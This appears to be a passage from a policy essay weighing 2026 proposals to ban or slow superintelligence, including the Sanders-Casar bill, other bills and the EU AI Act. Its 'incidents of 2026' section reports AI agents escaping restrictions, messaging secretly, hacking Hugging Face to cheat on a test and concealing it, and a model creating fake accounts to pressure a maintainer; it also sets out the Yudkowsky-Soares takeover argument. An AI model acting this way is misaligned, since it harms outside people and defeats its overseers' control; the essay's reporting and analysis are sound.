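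This argument applies only to general-purpose models. Spam filters and programs that look for tumours in X-rays cannot break into a hospital's computers, but a ban on the whole field would prohibit them too. Such a ban would also be very hard to enforce. A student can train a small neural network on a laptop in an afternoon, so the police would have to monitor ordinary computers.

Some opponents of AI worry more about harms that grow with the size of the industry, such as its use of electricity, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to address. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

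Senator Bernie Sanders addressed both worries in March 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. A draft released by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Opposition to the data centres has united unusual allies, including Sanders and Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). But the bill is a blunt way to reduce the danger, because it would hold back a cancer researcher who needs more computing power while companies could keep training new models in existing centres.

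### The case against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known argument for a ban on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust its numbers until it behaves well in training.
2. Many different goals would produce good behaviour in training, so the system will probably have some that its developers did not intend.
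3. A superintelligence with almost any such goals would have a use for the world's energy and materials, and a reason to stop people from interfering.
4. It would be capable of killing everyone, and nobody would get a second attempt.

They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people invented contraception.

Critics reply that developers have more control than natural selection had. Developers train a system on human writing, watch how it behaves and retrain it when it goes wrong, so they will have had years of practice on weaker systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this practice will help enough, because a system that could defeat humanity may behave differently from one that could not. Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and nobody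 can safely run the test that would settle it.

A reader can support a ban without sharing their near-certainty. Hardly anyone disputes one step of their argument, the account of how developers train AI. If each of the other three steps has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, given the steps before it, the risk is still 12.5 per cent, above many of Jones's cut-offs.

Their proposed ban would cover much more than superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would ban the publication of research into more efficient AI methods. They want this safety margin because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also asked for a safety margin, but theirs affected few researchers, while this one covers the work of thousands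 and would close a large part of the field to prevent one capability.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and three colleagues proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that nobody build superintelligence for 20 years. They would enforce this partly by banning abilities that might lead to it, such as improving other AI systems at machine speed or escaping the computer meant to contain the system. Testers can look for these abilities in existing systems, but the abilities are close to useful ones. An AI that is good at improving software will probably also be good at improving the software that trains AI.

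### The incidents of 2026

For years the evidence that developers might lose control of AI came mostly from theory and staged experiments. In July 2026 the public learned of a real case at OpenAI, which had been testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

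The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to help them complete an assignment, and that they tried to hide what they were doing while acknowledging to each other that it broke their instructions. They were cheating on a test and do not seem to have been after power or money. That makes the case less sinister than it first sounds, but the argument for a ban requires only that a system pursue its task by means its developers have forbidden, as these agents did.

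Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model had also uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

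A model that believes it is attacking a simulation is much less worrying than one that knows it is attacking a person. In a separate incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the same model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. So believing the target is simulated does not fully explain the attacks, at least for that model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some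 of the improvement may be due to their recognising the test.

The incidents are direct evidence that developers need better containment, since disconnecting the test computers would have prevented the four at Anthropic. They are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, because the systems involved fell well short of it, but they are still troubling. A company that takes two weeks to discover that its agents have escaped would be too late to stop one that can do irreversible damage in a day.

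Sanders's office also warned that people had used AI to create new viruses, which might lead to biological weapons. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed working viruses with AI in 2025, but these infect only bacteria. They used the Evo family of genetic models, which can't hold a conversation and are far from superintelligent. A narrow tool can therefore be dangerous too, and a ban on general superintelligence alone would not cover it.

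### How the laws define superintelligence

A law that threatens people with prison needs a definition clear enough for them to know beforehand whether they would be breaking it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, but their summary of the bill and a report on its text give different definitions of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their two-page summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which would include human-level AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text of the bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

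The difference could decide a case. Suppose a system does better than people at 40 tasks out of 100, equally well at 20 and worse at 40. It would probably fall under the summary's wording, because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, but it would not meet the test in the bill, because it beats them at only 40.

Both documents also have a second definition, covering any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. The summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. This definition is closer to what people fear, but it would be hard for a developer to show that a system lacked the ability, or for a prosecutor to show that it had it.

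The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, defines superintelligence by three traits, all of which a system must have. One is a potential ability to modify itself in ways that could escape human control, so a system that outperformed all humans but could not alter itself would not count. The bill would require companies to submit their largest models for government testing or pay at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban superintelligence. Officials would also prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

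ControlAI drafted the British bill. Pinsent Masons reports that the bill's definition covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities. The definition does not mention intelligence.

| Text | What counts | Does human-level AI count? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
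| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | AI that works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might modify itself to escape control | Yes, if it has the other two traits |
| Summary of Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Yes |
| Text of Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that beats people at most tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Not if it only equals them and is no threat to humanity |
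| British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | Only if it has that power |

The British version is tied most closely to the danger. It would exempt a machine that was brilliant at mathematics but had no means of attacking anyone. But it might also cover a simple program that was very good at disabling police computers, though that is far from superintelligence in the usual sense.

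Whether existing AI beats "human" performance depends on which humans a court compares it with. Today's best models write better code and solve harder equations than most adults can, but they do worse against professionals. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. By that measure the model does not beat professionals at most tasks, but a court might decide that it beats the average person.

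### The ban on precursors

The argument over "match or exceed" may not matter much, because the American bill prohibits much more. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including for use inside a company.

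The six include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying its own functions. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a strict reading of "deceive" would cover nearly all chatbots.

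The sponsors' press release stated that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the most advanced AI now in use. This is a fair reading of the wording, though the new regulator might interpret it more generously. The sponsors also want the regulator to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect companies to alter some models instead of destroying them. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a skill from a large model, and researchers who try often find that a little extra training brings it back.

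Casar is right that the bill would not stop all AI, since it would still allow small, specialised systems. But its ban on precursors comes close to banning the current generation of general-purpose AI. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that they could lose the AI assistant they already use.

### The pause, the penalties and the bill's prospects

Besides the permanent bans, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' more detailed summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that many for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would also cover systems much less capable than today's best. Hawley and Blumenthal set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which may be too high to cover many systems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in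 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is unusual because it depends on hiring and rulemaking rather than on what researchers learn about safety. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them quickly and write lenient rules. After the pause, as Stan explains, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before starting a new system.

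People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A bomb maker knows what the bomb is, but an AI developer often discovers a model's abilities only by testing it, and might then possess something illegal. Some companies could test less to avoid this. A prosecutor could answer that failing to test is reckless, but the law would be safer if it protected companies that promptly reported what they found.

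The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump opposes limits of this kind. Several employees of AI companies support it, including Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". But the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a more measured approach. The British bill is also unlikely to pass, because private members' bills rarely become law and the government will not back this one.

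By November Casar was considering a smaller, "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He told an interviewer that it might win some Republican votes. The day before he took up the cause online, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research. The larger bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A definition would have to distinguish an engineer who asks an AI to write some code from a laboratory in which AI runs the whole cycle. Many projects at the leading companies now fall between the two.

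### Slowing the leading companies

Many governments would rather slow AI than ban any of it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes a week at the United Nations in September 2026. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. A UN-supported scientific panel had just warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the Security Council with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

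Slowing down could help even without a ban. Suppose researchers need six years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and companies are four years from building one. If the companies worked at two-thirds of their present speed, the researchers would be ready in time. This assumes that work on control would not slow down too, which is doubtful because researchers study control by experimenting on the newest models. It also assumes that the researchers will succeed, and that somebody can measure the companies' pace well enough to limit it.

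The main objection is that nobody has said who would set the pace or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked for licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Sanders's office points out that Meta has already promised to "stop development", OpenAI to "halt further development", and Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. It complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The companies can reply that they judged their safeguards adequate each time. But each company, like Origin Genomics with its safety thresholds, decides for itself when its promise applies, and its rivals gain while it waits.

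### Banning particular uses

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Since February 2025 it has forbidden certain practices:

- manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty to do so
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of it
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
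- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by race, religion or sexual orientation from their physical features
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child

A company that ignores these bans can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The main advantage of the bans is that the rest of AI can continue. Europeans may not use a model to guess whether schoolchildren are bored, for example, but they may use the same model for translation. The bans also deal with harms that people can identify now, such as false arrests, and do not depend on forecasts about machines that nobody has built.

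Enforcing them still involves judging purpose, as it does under the Biological Weapons Convention. A shop could lawfully use camera software to count its customers and then quietly use the same software to sort them. The Act also excludes military systems, where some of the most dangerous applications are likely to appear.

A deeper problem is that a ban on uses doesn't address harm that no user chose. Nobody at OpenAI instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack took place during a test, before there was any customer to regulate. To cover such harm, the Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. These rules would not stop a company from building a superintelligence if it completed the assessments.

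American lawmakers have also proposed a much lighter measure, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely. The guidelines might have helped careful companies configure their tests properly, but a company under pressure from competitors could ignore them.

### The case for doing little

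President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI development as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said that America was far ahead of China. The best argument for his position is that an American pause would not bind anyone else. If China continued developing AI, the danger might remain the same while a rival government gained control of the most powerful systems. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Under his bill, the government would have to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin without one.

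Trump's claim to a large lead weakens his own argument. If America were a year ahead, it could pause for six months and still be six months ahead, provided the pause did not help its rivals catch up. Winning the race is also worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes no difference which country finishes first. Sanders compared the problem with the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Cappelletti reported that AI safety would be central to Trump's own talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that week.

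The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject exceptional measures for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt inventions slowly. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In the researchers' view, slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct problems. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very clever system can do little damage unless people give it access to money, machines or weapons.

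"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a policy designed for superintelligence would make the world worse if AI is a normal technology. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power, and a flaw in one company's model would then affect almost everyone. The paper argues instead for resilience, which means strengthening defences so that society can absorb attacks and accidents.

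The mathematical results of 2026 came very quickly, but they do not refute this account, because a mathematician can use a proof without any institution changing how it works. The hacking incidents challenge the account more seriously. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them. An attacker can use a new ability on the day it appears, while a hospital may take years to replace its software, so slow adoption can leave people more exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that ordinary precautions would have prevented several of the incidents, and nobody has suggested that any of them did lasting harm.

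Their advice on resilience is worth taking whether or not governments ban anything. It is a less convincing reason to do nothing more, because resilience relies on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control would want both stronger defences and a limit on the systems that might cause it.

### What narrow tools can do

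Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often say that people could keep most of AI's benefits by building narrow tools. Aguirre wrote that people can build "controllable AI tools" that cure diseases and help science. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has cited self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples.

Some specialised AI systems have produced impressive results. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins whose structures scientists had already measured, and has used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million others. Previously, working out one structure could take a researcher months or years. AlphaFold cannot write an email or hack a computer. Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes involving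 serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company had used its own specialised software to choose the drug's target and design the molecule.

In mathematics, general-purpose models have outperformed earlier specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one of the solutions took three days. A year later general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

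The results of 2026 were far larger. By the pseudonymous analyst djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), people and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The origin of the proof is clearest for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A start-up's research system found that proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased model from Anthropic, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous question of whether P equals NP. Both companies mainly build general-purpose models, so these proofs probably came from such models too, perhaps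 with extra training in mathematics.

| Benefit | Kind of AI behind it |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein structures | Specialised |
| Waymo's cars | Specialised, though Waymo has also experimented with a driving system built on a general-purpose model |
| Rentosertib | Mostly specialised |
| Olympiad silver standard, 2024 | Specialised |
| Olympiad gold standard, 2025 | General-purpose |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, 2026 | A research system running a general-purpose developer's model |
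| Proofs that VP ≠ VNP, 2026 | Probably general-purpose |

The claim about narrow tools is therefore persuasive for medicine and transport so far, but not for mathematics. It is also weak for programming, translation and everyday advice, which account for much of what people now do with AI. Under a 2023 ban on general-purpose models, specialised systems might have kept improving and proved some of the same theorems, but the record suggests they would have taken longer.

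None of these benefits required a superintelligence, if the word means a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. A ban that used the definition in the October 2025 statement could have left them all in place. The American bill's ban on precursors probably could not have, because the models that prove theorems come from companies whose models also find software flaws and speed up AI research. Much of the apparent disagreement about what a ban would sacrifice comes from people switching between these two kinds of ban.

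A developer could try to make a narrow product from a general model. For example, a system that could output only formal proofs would be fairly easy to trust, because a separate program can check every step. But the developer would still have the general model, and anyone who stole it could use it for something else.

Nobody knows what benefits a superintelligence would add to those of narrow AI tools. Its supporters hope it would find cures that no narrow tool could, and Bostrom had these benefits in mind when he calculated that living people might accept a very high risk. Both the benefits and the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict are speculative. A ban would give up any chance of the benefits for as long as it lasted.

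### When a company holds back one system

Developers sometimes decide not to release a particular system. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation, but it published that version nine months later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, which they could use to secure their software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

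These decisions each delay the release of one product, though they are sometimes cited as proof that the industry can restrain itself. The company keeps the method, the staff and usually the model, and can build a stronger one while the public waits for the first. Other companies can reach the same ability a few months later. Even a developer that deleted a system would not have given up the capability unless it also stopped trying to recreate it.

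Delaying a model's release can still be valuable if people use the time to repair the flaws the model has found, but it does less to prevent loss of control. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's agents had not been released to the public when they attacked Hugging Face.
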